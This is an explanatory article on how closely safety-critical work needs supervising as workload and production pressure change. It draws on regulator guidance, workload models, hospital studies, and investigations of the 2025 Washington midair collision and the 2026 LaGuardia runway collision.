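# How much supervision safety-critical work needs as workload and pressure change

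## What does a supervisor of safety-critical work do?

Safety-critical work is work in which an error or a missed task can kill or injure people or start a major accident. Air traffic controllers, railway signallers, anaesthetists and chemical plant operators all do it. Most work under some form of supervision, in which another person plans the work, watches part of it and can step in when it goes wrong.

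Regulators define safety-critical work in different ways. *The Offshore Management of Human Factors Inspection Guide* (2021), from Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), treats a task as critical if it affects the risk of a major accident or how that risk is managed, so testing a gas detector counts as much as opening a valve. In British rail law, *The Railways and Other Guided Transport Systems (Safety) Regulations 2006* instead list specific tasks, including driving, dispatching, signalling and maintenance, and cover them when they could significantly affect the health or safety of people on the system.

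The rail list of safety-critical work excludes installing and maintaining components when a competent safety-critical worker supervises and checks the job, but it always includes driving and signalling. The regulations contain no reason for this difference, but a likely one is that a checker can inspect a brake repair before the train leaves the depot, while a missed red signal can endanger the train before anyone can check it. Trainees may still drive or signal, but a competent safety-critical worker has to supervise them, according to *Safety critical work*, a guidance page from the Office of Rail and Road, the rail regulator.

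### The functions of supervision

Repairing a pump at a chemical plant involves most of a supervisor's duties. The supervisor plans the job and assigns people with the right skills. Before anyone opens the pipework, someone has to authorise the work, usually with a permit-to-work, a signed document that sets out the job, its hazards and the precautions. During the repair, the supervisor checks that the crew follow the procedure and steps in if they don't. The supervisor also coaches the crew throughout the job, especially new staff. If the pump catches fire, the supervisor may have to lead the first response.

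HSE's *Why is supervision important* gives much the same list and adds managing contractors. HSE also notes that many supervisors have a vital role in an emergency but are poorly trained for it. Supervisors also need specific competence to authorise work. The public inquiry into the 1988 explosion on Piper Alpha, a North Sea oil platform, concluded that the operating company had not made sure that a key supervisor was competent to run the permit system.

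Human Factors 101's *Supervision*, a practitioner's guide, divides the supervisor's role into fifteen functions. It lists decision-making and leadership twice each, once for normal conditions and once for abnormal ones. Listing them separately makes sense because a supervisor can run orderly shifts for years without anyone learning how they handle a fire.

If some members of a team can't cope, the supervisor should quickly give their tasks to others or do them personally, according to the Energy Institute's *Supervision* (2016), a briefing from the energy industry's professional body. The supervisor needs enough technical skill to recognise the problem. While the supervisor does one person's job, nobody may be watching the rest of the team, a risk the briefing does not discuss.

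Companies sometimes abolish the post of supervisor, but someone still has to carry out its functions. Research that HSE commissioned from the consultancy Entec found that many firms had replaced the single supervisor with team leaders and more self-management. HSE's *Different Types of Supervision and the Impact on Safety* therefore describes supervision as "a management function delivered by one or more people", who may be inside or outside the team. HSE holds that a self-managed team can work safely if it has the focus, competence and resources to deliver a clearly defined set of supervisory functions.

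Firms divide these functions in very different ways. Lardner's *Safety Implications of Self-Managed Teams* describes three British process companies. At a continuous chemical plant, each team had ten technicians and a leader who did the same work but had extra responsibility for emergencies. An offshore platform kept its supervisors but turned them into hands-off coaches who helped with non-routine problems. A batch plant had a manager on days only, backed by an on-call arrangement and a permanent incident response team. All three companies handed routine functions to the teams but kept specific arrangements for abnormal situations.

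Two of the companies reported no change in an already good safety record. The third saw an improvement but could not tell whether the new teams had caused it. This evidence is thin because the companies had volunteered and Lardner interviewed only a senior manager, an operational manager and one team member at each. Still, it suggests that a company can remove the supervisor's post without an obvious loss of safety, provided that other people take over the supervisor's functions.

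An explosion and fires broke out at the Longford gas plant in Australia in September 1998. In a passage that Human Factors 101 reproduces, the Royal Commission found that operators had departed from basic operating practices so often that the departures had become almost standard. The commissioners thought that adequate day-to-day supervision would have prevented this, and that a change in supervisors' responsibilities may have left the operators without it.

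### Five parts of supervision intensity

Supervision intensity is how much of the work a supervisor sees, how soon they see it, and how readily they can step in. Regulators expect it to vary. In Queensland's mines, the closeness of supervision must reflect the level of risk and the workers' skill and experience, according to the Department of Natural Resources, Mines and Energy's *Effective Safety and Health Supervision* (2008). The guidance calls this critically important where a written procedure is the main protection, because a worker who skips a step is then exposed to an uncontrolled hazard. The state's mining regulation also requires direct contact between supervisor and worker "at appropriate intervals", but doesn't specify the interval.

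"Closeness" bundles together at least five things, and an organisation can change any one of them while leaving the others alone.

A supervisor may check every case, a sample of cases, or only those that workers choose to bring. The supervisor can check before the act (for example, by issuing a permit or countersigning), during it, or afterwards from records. Checking beforehand can prevent harm but delays the work. A later check avoids that delay and may help the next patient or train, but it comes too late for the one involved.

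Span of control is the number of people or systems that one supervisor covers at the same time. The number alone can mislead because it leaves out the geographical spread of the people and areas, which Human Factors 101 lists as a separate limit on supervisors. Six people in one room are easier to cover than six across a refinery.

A supervisor's power to intervene depends on authority and skill. A supervisor who must telephone a manager before stopping a process has little authority. One with an electrical background who oversees mechanical fitters may lack some of the skill needed.

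A supervisor may be dedicated, meaning they only supervise during the period, or concurrent, meaning they also do front-line work. HSE's *Benchmarking employee supervisory processes in the chemical industry* calls them "non-working" and "working" supervisors, and reports both kinds in both low-risk and high-risk activities. Some supervisors fit neither description. Human Factors 101 uses the term "supervision by spreadsheets" for supervisors who have no front-line work but see little of the job because paperwork keeps them at a desk.

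A staffing ratio shows only how many workers each supervisor has. The two workplaces below are invented, and each has one supervisor for four workers under both of its rosters.

| | Emergency department, roster 1 | Emergency department, roster 2 | Plant control room, roster 1 | Plant control room, roster 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of work seen | Every patient | Patients a junior doctor asks about | Alarms from all four consoles | Whatever the operators call out |
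| Timing | Before the patient goes home | On request; otherwise from the notes next morning | During the work | On request; otherwise from the shift log |
| Span of control | 4 junior doctors | 4 junior doctors | 4 operators | 4 operators |
| Power to intervene | Can stop a discharge | Can stop a discharge, if asked in time | Can shut a unit down | Must phone a duty manager first |
| Supervisor's other work | None (dedicated) | Treats patients (concurrent) | None (dedicated) | Runs a fifth console (concurrent) |

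Suppose a junior doctor misreads a heart trace and decides to send the patient home. Under roster 1, the senior doctor sees the trace while the patient is still in the building. Under roster 2, nobody finds the error until the next morning, unless the junior doctor had doubts and asked. In the control room, suppose pressure rises slowly in one vessel while its operator deals with an alarm on another. The dedicated supervisor has a fair chance of noticing and can shut the unit down at once. The concurrent supervisor is looking at a different console and still has to make a phone call after hearing of the problem.

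A hospital can have senior staff and still provide too little supervision, so counting its consultants may reveal little about the problem. A 2001 inquiry into obstetric and gynaecological services at King Edward Memorial Hospital in Australia, quoted in Human Factors 101, listed inadequate supervision of junior medical staff, "particularly by the Hospital's consultants", among the more serious problems for patient safety.

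### Workload, underload and production pressure

Workload is how demanding tasks are relative to the capacity of the person or team doing them. A nurse who qualified last month has a higher workload than an experienced nurse with the same eight patients. Underload is demand so low that attention and readiness to respond decline. An operator who has watched a stable process for five hours of a night shift may be underloaded, and may respond slowly when an alarm sounds.

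Production pressure is pressure to keep up output, speed or savings that competes with safe working. It often comes with a high workload, but not always. A half-empty ward can be under pressure to send patients home early to save money, and managers of a very busy one may tell staff to take their time. Supervisors can pass the pressure on. Human Factors 101 argues that if a supervisor talks only about targets, workers are likely to conclude that getting the job done matters more than how they do it.

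A supervisor's workload is separate from the workers' workload. Paperwork, for example, increases only the supervisor's. The North Sea Offshore Authorities Forum's *Multi-National Audit 'Supervision'* (2008), a regulators' audit of 13 offshore platforms, found that administrative demands on supervisors were commonly high and growing. In the British sector, the auditors also heard anecdotally that onshore support staff were sending supervisors many requests for information and checks. A team can also be struggling while its supervisor has little to do. When a supervisor takes over a task from someone who can't cope, load moves from the worker to the supervisor.

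### Supervising machines

Automated systems now do much of the work under supervision. Engineers call it supervisory control when a person sets goals for an automated system, monitors it and intervenes when necessary. The classic account is *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior* (Sheridan and Hennessy, 1984), the report of a workshop of nine specialists for the US National Research Council. In its strict definition, the computer closes the control loop itself by reading sensors, acting on the process and reading the sensors again, while the person gives it starting conditions and occasional adjustments.

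Sheridan and Hennessy describe the supervisor's role as a cycle of five steps. The supervisor plans, instructs the computer, monitors its execution while making minor adjustments, intervenes if necessary, and learns from the result in order to plan better. The steps feed back on each other at different speeds. The supervisor alternates between monitoring and adjusting within very short intervals, gives new instructions some time after an intervention, and only slowly applies what was learned to the next plan. A minimal example of supervision is a lift operator who sees a passenger coming and presses "door open". In a nuclear power station, automatic safeguards respond to extreme faults, while people take the follow-up actions and handle less threatening failures entirely themselves.

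The name comes from an analogy with human staff, who turn general instructions into detailed actions and send back summaries. The analogy holds well enough for planning, watching and stepping in. One supervisor can also cover many machines, up to a limit that engineers call fan-out, beyond which some machines have to wait. The analogy fails in two ways that affect how closely a supervisor needs to watch.

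A machine may not signal when it could be wrong. An uncertain junior doctor can ask a question or at least look worried, but a controller with a stuck sensor keeps showing a steady, normal reading unless its designers gave it a way to detect the fault. Arrangements in which the supervisor waits for a call, like roster 2 in the emergency department, depend heavily on the worker knowing when to call. The difference is one of degree, since people also hide their doubts and designers can build in warnings, but the supervisor still has to judge those warnings. Sheridan and Hennessy observe that operators must assess both the system's performance and its reports on that performance, and that their trust in it determines how much time they spend checking.

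Many copies of a machine can also fail in the same way at once. Suppose ten workers each have a 1% chance of making a serious error in a given hour, independently. The chance that three or more of them make one in the same hour is about 1 in 8,800. If ten machines run identical software, with a 1% chance per hour of a condition that makes them all fail, the expected number of errors is the same, 0.1 per hour, but the chance that the supervisor faces ten failures together is 1 in 100. Both cases are idealised, since people who learned the same wrong procedure will also make errors together, and machines in different surroundings won't all meet the same condition. Even so, a supervisor who could comfortably handle the ten people might be unable to handle the ten machines.

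### When need and capacity diverge

The need for supervision can rise while the capacity to provide it falls. According to HSE's *Optimising hazard management by workforce engagement and supervision*, offshore oil companies have recognised that shorter working hours, increased activity and a shortage of skilled workers can erode safety unless training and supervision increase significantly.

A North Sea Offshore Authorities Forum audit of 13 platforms found that ageing installations needed more integrity and modification work, and so more supervision, while experienced supervisors were retiring. The remaining supervisors had heavier workloads and more people to oversee, and some new supervisors started before finishing their planned training. The auditors cautioned that the sample was too small for firm judgements about the whole industry, but they thought it very likely that the problems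 common to all the companies were industry-wide.

Cutting costs can have a similar effect. Brabazon and Conlin (2001), in *Assessing the safety of staffing arrangements for process operations*, developed a method for checking staffing levels after HSE saw chemical sites cutting their operating teams. A smaller team might be unable to control abnormal and emergency conditions. Giving one person two jobs in a control room or tower is a smaller, temporary cut of the same kind, usually made because demand is expected to be low. The tower at Washington's National Airport had combined positions on the night of the January 2025 midair collision.

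Some invented figures for the emergency department illustrate the divergence. On an ordinary afternoon, each of the four junior doctors sees two patients an hour, and the senior doctor needs four minutes to check each decision, or 32 minutes of checking an hour. In the evening, each junior sees three patients an hour, and the cases are more unusual, so each check takes six minutes and the total rises to 72. Because of the queue, the senior doctor also spends 25 minutes of each hour treating patients. The remaining 35 minutes are enough to check only five of the twelve decisions. The department has moved from roster 1 towards roster 2, even though it still has one senior doctor for four juniors.

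## How do workload and pressure change the work being supervised?

Real staff change how they work as a queue grows, unlike the junior doctors in the emergency department example, who worked the same way all evening. They speed up, take urgent cases first, skip details and put off whatever can wait. Most of these responses are sensible, and they often work for a while. But the supervisor is then overseeing work that differs from the written procedure.

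### How a shortcut becomes normal

Suppose the procedure for the pump repair requires one gas test before the crew open the pipework and another after their break. One busy afternoon the crew skip the second test, which saves ten minutes. Nothing goes wrong, so they skip it again the next time they are behind, and eventually they skip it even when they have time.

The crew wrongly learn that skipping the second test is safe, because they rarely see evidence of danger. If the test would find gas once in 500 repairs, a crew that skips it on 100 repairs in a year has an 82% chance that none of the skipped tests would have found gas. Even if gas is present, it needs a source of ignition to burn. Skipping the test saves ten minutes every time. A supervisor who judges the crew by results sees a team that finishes on time and has no accidents.

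Supervisors can see some effects of a high workload long before anyone gets hurt. Human Factors 101's *Staffing levels & Workload* lists late safety-critical tasks and a maintenance backlog among the signs of too few staff, and a supervisor can count overdue jobs. A skipped gas test is harder to spot, especially if the crew record it as done.

### Rasmussen's model of drift

*Risk management in a dynamic society* (Rasmussen, 1997) gives the best-known general account of this process. In its model, work takes place inside three boundaries. The organisation fails economically beyond the first, and the workload is unacceptable beyond the second. The third is the limit of acceptable performance, and crossing it can cause an accident.

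Inside the boundaries, people have a lot of freedom in how they do the job, and they vary it constantly as conditions change. Rasmussen compares this variation to the random movement of gas molecules. Two pressures give the movement a direction. Managers press for lower costs, and workers find ways of doing the job with less effort. Both pressures move the work away from the first two boundaries and towards the third.

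Backup protections make the drift hard to notice. A hazardous plant usually has several layers of defence, so breaching one has no visible effect. The skipped gas test is dangerous if somebody else failed to isolate the pipe properly, and that person may be counting on the gas test. Rasmussen mapped the decisions behind the 1987 capsizing of a ferry at Zeebrugge. They involved the ship's design, passenger numbers, the berths and the pressure to sail on time. Separate departments had made them, and none could easily see the whole situation.

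In Rasmussen's model, a safety campaign can hold the drift back only while it continues. If engineers add a safety margin, people are likely to adapt and use it up. Looking for broken rules doesn't help supervisors much either, because workers almost never follow rules to the letter and most departures are harmless. Rasmussen considers many violations rational given the workload and the time available. He prefers to show people where the real limits are and let them practise coping near those limits.

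Rasmussen supports the model with court reports on Bhopal, Flixborough, Zeebrugge and Chernobyl. This is weak evidence because all four cases ended in disaster, and the sample leaves out companies that faced the same cost pressure and didn't drift. The operators at Longford also fit the model, but investigators looked for their departures from basic practice after the explosion.

The model can also be made to fit almost any outcome after the fact, since a company that stays safe under pressure may have a strong safety campaign. A fair test would measure the drift before any accident. Researchers could record how often crews complete the second gas test at plants where cost pressure is rising and at plants where it is steady. If crews at the pressured plants kept completing the test as often as before, without any extra safety effort, that would count against Rasmussen. The proposed mechanism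 would also be in doubt if crews skipped steps just as often when the consequences were immediate and obvious, or if added safety margins were still intact years later.

### When a backlog feeds itself

Drift takes months or years, but a team can become overloaded within minutes. Rudolph and Repenning (2002), in *Disaster Dynamics*, built a mathematical model of how this happens. They began by analyzing the 1977 runway collision at Tenerife, which killed 583 people after a series of minor disruptions.

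The model follows interruptions, meaning unexpected events that stop people from completing what they were doing. It includes only interruptions that the staff know how to handle. New ones join a backlog and stay there until someone resolves them correctly, so a mistake leaves the backlog as it was. Stress is the speed at which staff would have to work to clear the backlog within a target time, divided by their normal speed:

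- Change in backlog per minute = new interruptions − resolved interruptions
- Stress = (backlog ÷ target time) ÷ normal resolution rate
- Resolved interruptions per minute = normal resolution rate × the effect of stress

Stress improves performance up to a point, then worsens it. When the backlog is moderate, extra interruptions make people work faster, so the backlog shrinks again. But if it is already large, they make people slower and more error-prone, so the backlog grows and slows them further.

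In their simulation of an organisation, Rudolph and Repenning set the normal rate at ten interruptions a minute and the target time at one minute. The organisation recovered when they doubled the rate for one minute, but collapsed when they raised it by 120% for one minute, even though the rate then returned to normal.

Suppose, for example, that a control room team is dealing with alarms and calls, with the same normal rate and target time, and that the effect of stress s follows an invented curve, s − s²/4. With a backlog of B items, the team then resolves B − B²/40 items a minute. It works fastest, at ten items a minute, when the backlog is 20, and resolves nothing when the backlog is 40.

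If 7.5 new items arrive each minute, the backlog settles at 10, where the team resolves items as fast as they arrive. The two rates also match at a backlog of 30, but this balance is unstable. If a fault suddenly adds 18 items to the usual 10, the backlog rises to 28. At that level the team resolves 8.4 items a minute, slightly more than arrive, and the backlog falls to 12 within nine minutes. If the fault adds 22 items instead, the backlog rises to 32, where the team resolves only 6.4 a minute, and it reaches 40 in less than three minutes.

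A supervisor who steps in immediately after the larger fault can rescue the team by taking three items off it, but one who waits two minutes would have to take seven.

The same team can absorb much less when it is already busy:

| New items per minute | Backlog at which the team settles | Backlog at which it tips | Gap between the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.1 | 6 | 34 | 28 |
| 6.4 | 8 | 32 | 24 |
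| 7.5 | 10 | 30 | 20 |
| 8.4 | 12 | 28 | 16 |
| 9.6 | 16 | 24 | 8 |
| 10 | 20 | 20 | 0 |

A supervisor can't judge from average workload alone how close the team is to trouble. In another of Rudolph and Repenning's simulations, the average stayed the same but arrivals varied twice as much from minute to minute. The organisation coped for more than fifty minutes, then collapsed within a few minutes. Output can also be misleading. In the control room example, the team resolves more items per minute than usual as the backlog climbs from 10 to 20, so it seems to be performing at its best when it has lost half its margin. Rudolph and Repenning suggest that managers watch for a growing backlog along with output that rises and then falls.

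The curve is the weakest part of the model. It comes from the Yerkes-Dodson law, which began with experiments that gave electric shocks to mice in a maze, and critics have questioned both the original results and how widely psychologists apply them. Rudolph and Repenning answer that the curve has better support for tasks under severe time pressure, which are the tasks they model. They also assume that staff can't safely ignore any interruption, whereas a real team can sometimes turn work away. Morrison and Rudolph later used simulation to apply the same ideas to emergency departments. These models show that a tipping point follows from plausible assumptions, but we need data to find out whether real workplaces have one.

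### Evidence from hospitals

Hospitals record when patients arrive, leave and die, so researchers can compare busy and quiet periods. In *The Impact of Work Load on Service Time and Patient Safety*, Kc and Terwiesch (2009) studied two very different jobs at one American teaching hospital, using records of about 17,000 trips by porters moving patients and of 2,740 heart and chest surgery patients admitted between 2003 and 2006.

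The porters are a useful check because they can't save time by sending a patient home early. When the load rose by 20%, they finished their trips about 3% faster, but they slowed down after several hours of unusually heavy work. Nobody recorded their mistakes, so we don't know whether the faster trips were less safe.

The surgery unit showed the same pattern. When load was 10% higher, patients' stays were roughly 20% shorter, although the estimate falls to about 5% when the analysis leaves out earlier overwork. The direction of the effect is therefore more reliable than its size. But a week with load one percentage point of bed capacity above normal lengthened the next patient's stay by about six hours.

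Overwork in the week before a patient arrived had a statistically significant effect on the risk of dying in hospital, but how full the unit was during the patient's stay did not. Ten percentage points of overwork went with a rise of 2.2 percentage points in the death rate, from an average of 6.8% to about 9%. The estimate is imprecise, with a published range of a 7% to 90% increase in the odds of death. Patients who left a day early were also slightly more likely to die in the following month, but the study linked fewer than one early discharge in a thousand to a death.

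If this result holds elsewhere, a supervisor should worry less about one busy afternoon than about the end of a busy week, when the team may look no busier than usual. However, the study was observational and covered a single hospital, and the researchers inferred fatigue from bed numbers without measuring it.

*Stress on the Ward* (Kuntz, Mennicken and Scholtes, 2015) looked for a hospital occupancy level above which deaths rise sharply. It used the records of 82,280 patients with one of six dangerous conditions, including heart attacks and heart failure, in 256 departments of 83 German hospitals in 2004 and 2005. Deaths rose sharply once occupancy passed 92.5%, according to Cambridge Judge Business School's *Researchers identify the safety tipping point at which hospitals fail* (2014).

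Kuntz and colleagues argue that a hospital can absorb extra patients as long as managers can find more capacity. When they no longer can, front-line staff have to ration care, and stress also makes them more likely to make mistakes.

The two studies disagree less than they seem to. The American unit was 78% full on average, with a standard deviation of about nine percentage points, so few of its patients would have been there when it was close to 92.5% full. Load can show no effect over a unit's normal range and still have one above some higher threshold.

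The figure of 92.5% calls for caution, partly because occupied beds are a rough measure of workload. A full ward with extra nurses may be safer than a half-full one without them. A smooth but steep rise in deaths can also look like a threshold when researchers search for the best place to put one. The data are also more than twenty years old. A stronger test would use hourly staffing records and a threshold chosen before looking at the deaths.

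*Past the Point of Speeding Up* also points to a limit on how far staff can shorten hospital stays by working faster. It reports an N-shaped relationship between length of stay and occupancy, in which stays first lengthen as the hospital fills, then shorten as staff speed up, and finally lengthen again when working harder no longer compensates. The final rise resembles what happens to Rudolph and Repenning's overloaded team, but it doesn't show by itself that a backlog is slowing the work and so growing further. A full hospital could also slow down because patients are waiting for scans or operating theatres.

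### Errors when little is happening

Underload can also cause errors, and lapses of attention are only part of the reason. Someone who expects a quiet hour may stop making routine checks, and combined positions can leave one person with more to do than the traffic suggests. (Watching automation for rare faults causes a related loss of vigilance.)

Air traffic control is a good place to study the effects of workload because controllers' mistakes have an exact definition. An operational error occurs when a fault in the air traffic system lets an aircraft come closer than the rules allow to another aircraft, the ground or an obstacle. *A Human Factors Review of the Operational Error Literature* (Schroeder, Bailey and colleagues, 2006), written for the US Federal Aviation Administration, covers decades of research on these errors. Total national traffic best predicted the number of errors, but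 as it grew, the traffic in a sector (the block of airspace that a controller handles) at the time of an error generally stayed the same.

One likely explanation is that growth mainly added sectors and busy hours, rather than more aircraft per controller. The number of errors would then rise because there was more flying, even if controllers were no more overloaded than before.

A relatively high share of errors also happened in a controller's first twenty minutes on position, but this is hard to interpret without knowing how long controllers worked. If they typically worked for an hour at a time, a third of the errors would fall in the first twenty minutes even if errors were spread evenly. If the risk is higher early on, one possible reason is that a controller who has just started may not yet have a full picture of the traffic, however many aircraft there are.

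The same problem affects any claim about quiet periods. Suppose a control centre has 10 quiet hours a day, with 10 aircraft an hour, and 14 busy hours, with 50 aircraft an hour. In a year it records 4 errors in the quiet hours and 14 in the busy ones. Most errors happen in the busy hours, and the error rate per hour is two and a half times as high then. But the error rate per aircraft is twice as high in the quiet hours, which have more than a fifth of the errors and only an eighth of the traffic.

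A manager needs the rate per hour to decide which hours a supervisor should cover, because the manager has to ration the supervisor's time. Checking whether controllers are handling each flight carefully enough requires the rate per aircraft.

The American records are not good enough to show whether light traffic raises the error rate. Several studies in the review linked errors to lapses in perception or vigilance, but the official error form held too little information to examine this properly. One study found that higher percentages of errors occurred in moderately to highly complex traffic, but those percentages are not error rates. Radar centres detected errors automatically, while towers relied on people to report them. Schroeder and colleagues recommended collecting data on normal operations, which researchers would need to calculate error rates.

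### Busy work and unusual work

The need for supervision doesn't necessarily rise in proportion to workload. In the control room example, when work increases by 25%, from 5.1 to 6.4 items a minute, the team loses only a seventh of its safety margin. When it increases by 28%, from 7.5 to 9.6, the team loses 60% of its margin. A supervisor could reasonably leave a moderately busy team alone, then have to watch it very closely after a small further rise in workload. A nearly idle team may also need more attention than you'd expect from its workload.

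Unusual work can need closer supervision even when output is low. A chemical plant produces little while it is starting up, but its operators have more to do than during steady production. Human Factors 101 quotes the US investigators of the 2005 disaster at BP's Texas City refinery, who cited research in which operators' workload more than doubled during upsets. By BP's own assessment, the refinery operator's routine duties already nearly filled the available time, and the start-up added to them. The same could apply to a control tower using a runway layout that its controllers rarely see.

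In the evening, the emergency department had more patients and more unusual cases, and the checking needed rose from 32 to 72 minutes an hour. Either change alone would have raised it to 48 minutes, so a manager who counted only patients would have underestimated the checking needed.

Teams also need different help with a heavy workload than with an unfamiliar problem. Rudolph and Repenning argue that a team overloaded with familiar problems should stick to its routines and shed work if it can, because the backlog grows while it stops to think. A team facing something new may need to stop and question its assumptions. In many emergencies a team has to do both at once, and a supervisor with no front-line tasks can question the assumptions while the rest of the team keeps the backlog down.

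## What happens when supervision fails at a busy moment?

In three accidents, nobody stood back from the front-line work and questioned what was happening. The supervisor at Washington's National Airport was in the control tower but missed a build-up of traffic. At LaGuardia Airport in New York, the controller in charge was handling an emergency elsewhere on the airfield. At the Texas City refinery, the supervisor who knew the unit had left the site. Investigators have published final reports on the Washington and Texas City accidents but have not yet determined the cause of the LaGuardia accident.

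### Washington, January 2025

On the evening of 29 January 2025, an Army helicopter and an airliner collided half a mile from National Airport (DCA), killing all 67 people on board the two aircraft. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American transport accidents, completed its work a year later. Its chairwoman, Jennifer Homendy, gave Congress the full analysis in *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision*.

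The tower could assign separate controllers to helicopters and to planes using the runways. That night one controller did both jobs, with an assistant helping him watch the traffic. An operations supervisor, who had no traffic of his own, decided whether to split the jobs. The tower was below its staffing target, but the NTSB found that enough people were on duty to fill both jobs (finding 11). A staff shortage therefore doesn't explain the decision to leave the jobs combined.

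In the twenty minutes before the collision, the controller handled between 7 and 12 aircraft at a time. About 10 to 15 minutes before the collision, when he had five helicopters and five planes, he felt "a little overwhelmed". He thought about asking for the work to be split with another controller, but a helicopter left and he carried on. He later said that two more helicopters would have made him ask. Ninety seconds before the collision, he again had five helicopters but now had seven planes, which his threshold for asking didn't count. In the last two minutes there were 29 radio transmissions, about one every four seconds. The tower's procedures gave controllers no guidance on when to ask for relief.

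The NTSB concluded that keeping the jobs combined had increased the controller's workload and harmed his awareness of the traffic (finding 16). It also found that the tower should have split the jobs, given the amount and complexity of the traffic (finding 18). It said only that, with a second controller, the helicopter crew "might" have received an earlier and more useful warning (finding 17). That caution seems right, because the crew twice told the controller that they could see the airliner.

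Some controllers told investigators that they preferred the combined position because not having to coordinate with a colleague gave them less work and a better picture of the traffic. This makes sense when traffic is light. As an invented example, suppose each aircraft takes four seconds of attention a minute, and coordination takes each controller another eight. With four aircraft, a controller working alone is busy for 16 seconds a minute, and so is each of two controllers handling two aircraft. With 12 aircraft, a lone controller is busy for 48 seconds. If one controller takes the seven planes and another takes the five helicopters, they are busy for 36 and 28 seconds. Combining the positions could therefore mean less work for each controller in light traffic, and splitting them could mean less in heavy traffic.

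### The supervisor in the Washington tower

The supervisor had been working for more than four hours, including more than two in the supervisor's position. He was listening to the controller through a speaker and looking out of the window. There had been five helicopters at once in the previous hour, but he told investigators that there had been only one at a time and so no need to split the jobs. He saw the collision but couldn't recall the details of the traffic and didn't remember the automatic conflict alert. The alert first went off 26 seconds before the collision, according to Soper's (2026) presentation to the board, *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342*. Wilson (2026), in another presentation with the same title, noted that these alerts were common at the airport and that staff might have become desensitised to them.

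The NTSB concluded that the supervisor was probably less alert because of his long time in position and his complacency (finding 20). It also found that he was unlikely to have been fatigued (finding 13). These findings are compatible because finding 13 concerns his sleep and time awake, while finding 20 concerns how long he had been watching without a break.

Under a union agreement, controllers at the tower should not work more than two hours without a break. The agreement does not cover supervisors, who sometimes supervise for a whole shift. The NTSB found that this lack of mandatory relief conflicts with research on sustained attention (finding 21) and recommended time limits for supervisors.

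Nobody measured the supervisor's alertness, so finding 20 is an inference. In testimony, Homendy based it on the supervisor's hours, what he missed, and a 1989 simulation in which people took longer to spot complex conflicts after more than 90 minutes of watching. But a rested supervisor might also have left the jobs combined if the arrangement had never caused trouble before, and a break would do little to correct that kind of complacency.

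The NTSB's other main recommendation, which might do more, was for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs American air traffic control, to give supervisors a risk assessment tool. The NTSB thought such a tool would probably have helped this supervisor identify the night's risks, which included darkness, steady helicopter traffic and planes arriving closer together than the tower had requested (finding 25).

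The supervisor was also working under a rule that had weakened. Soper reports that under the 2016 rule the helicopter position "must be open" during specified hours. By 2023 the tower "must normally" separate it, and by 2024 it "should normally" do so. The 2024 revision also dropped the requirement to record why a supervisor had combined the jobs. On the day of the accident, the helicopter position had its own controller for less than an hour and a half. This resembles Rasmussen's drift, except that the written rule changed too. It isn't clear whether the rule change led to the practice or was made to match it.

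Supervision was only part of the problem. The NTSB's *Midair Collision PSA Airlines Bombardier CRJ700 Airplane and Sikorsky UH-60 Military Helicopter* begins its statement of probable cause with the FAA, which had put a helicopter route close to a runway approach and had not acted on earlier recommendations to reduce the collision risk. The air traffic system also relied too heavily on pilots to see and avoid each other. The helicopter crew failed to keep clear of the airliner, and they were flying too high because the Army had not made sure pilots understood the errors in their altimeters. The tower team's high workload and the lack of a risk assessment process were also causes. A more alert supervisor might have prevented this collision, but the route would still have been dangerous.

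The NTSB published the FAA's replies to its recommendations in May 2026. The FAA told The Air Current, an aviation news service, that it had fully addressed seven of the nearly three dozen recommendations and planned to address more than half by the end of 2027. The FAA has also stopped helicopters and planes from relying on visual separation in most controlled airspace. The Air Current found many of the replies vague and reports no specific commitment on supervisors' time limits or the risk assessment tool. The FAA has promised an update on every recommendation by 31 May 2027.

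### LaGuardia, March 2026

Late on 22 March 2026, a regional jet landing at LaGuardia hit a fire truck that was crossing the runway. Both pilots died, and 39 people went to hospital. The NTSB's *Jazz Aviation, Air Canada Express Flight 8646 Collides with Fire Truck* (2026) is a preliminary account and may change.

Two controllers were on duty. The local controller handled the runways, and the other, the controller-in-charge, took on the supervisor's duties. The controller-in-charge also controlled ground traffic and, according to the public radio station WYSU (2026), gave departing pilots their clearances. In *Counterfactual Safety Modeling*, a paper from the research organisation MITRE, Öztürk calls this a concurrent controller/supervisor role.

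Shortly before the LaGuardia collision, another plane abandoned two take-offs and declared an emergency because of a smell in the cabin. CNN's *Firefighter heard ‘stop stop stop’ before deadly LaGuardia collision* reports that the controller-in-charge coordinated the response while the local controller took on the ground radio frequency in addition to his own. The emergency added to the local controller's work and occupied the only other person in the tower who could have supervised him.

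The local controller cleared the jet to land at 11:35:07 pm. At 11:37:04, with the jet 130 feet above the ground, he told the fire trucks to cross the same runway. Eight seconds later, according to the timeline in CBS News' *Firefighter in deadly LaGuardia Airport runway crash heard "stop" message*, he first ordered them to stop, and the jet hit one of the trucks about twelve seconds after that.

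A dedicated supervisor would have had little time to catch the mistake. In a study the NTSB cited in its Washington analysis, expert tower controllers took between 14 and 204 seconds on average to detect abnormal events. At LaGuardia, about 20 seconds passed between the clearance to cross and the collision. A third person would probably have been more useful a few minutes earlier, managing the emergency so that the controller-in-charge could keep the ground frequency. This is an inference from the timeline, and the NTSB has not said that a third person would have prevented the collision.

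Delays had also pushed the tower's traffic after 10 pm to more than double the scheduled level, according to AP's *Seconds before LaGuardia crash, controller cleared the fire truck to cross* (2026). Two controllers are typical for a late-night shift, and the FAA has required at least two since 2018, after several fell asleep while working alone. In 2023 the FAA told supervisors to give their full attention to the airfield during peak hours, but a tower staffed for scheduled peaks may have no dedicated supervisor when delays create a peak late at night.

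The NTSB has not decided whether the tower broke its own rules when one controller temporarily used both frequencies. *LaGuardia controller staffing may have violated procedures on night of collision*, a Reuters report carried by Arab News, says that a 2023 procedure barred the tower from reducing to a single position until midnight or 90 minutes into a shift, whichever was later. The accident happened at 11:37 pm, less than an hour into the local controller's shift. However, the tower still had two controllers, which the NTSB's preliminary report says matched the schedule.

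In August 2026 the FAA moved to dismiss two other controllers after determining that they had left an hour early that night, according to ABC7 New York's *2 air traffic controllers left early* (2026). *Na dodelijke crash* (2026), a Dutch aviation news report from Up in the Sky, states that American controllers often leave early, which they may do with a supervisor's permission, and that nobody yet knows how far thin staffing contributed to the crash.

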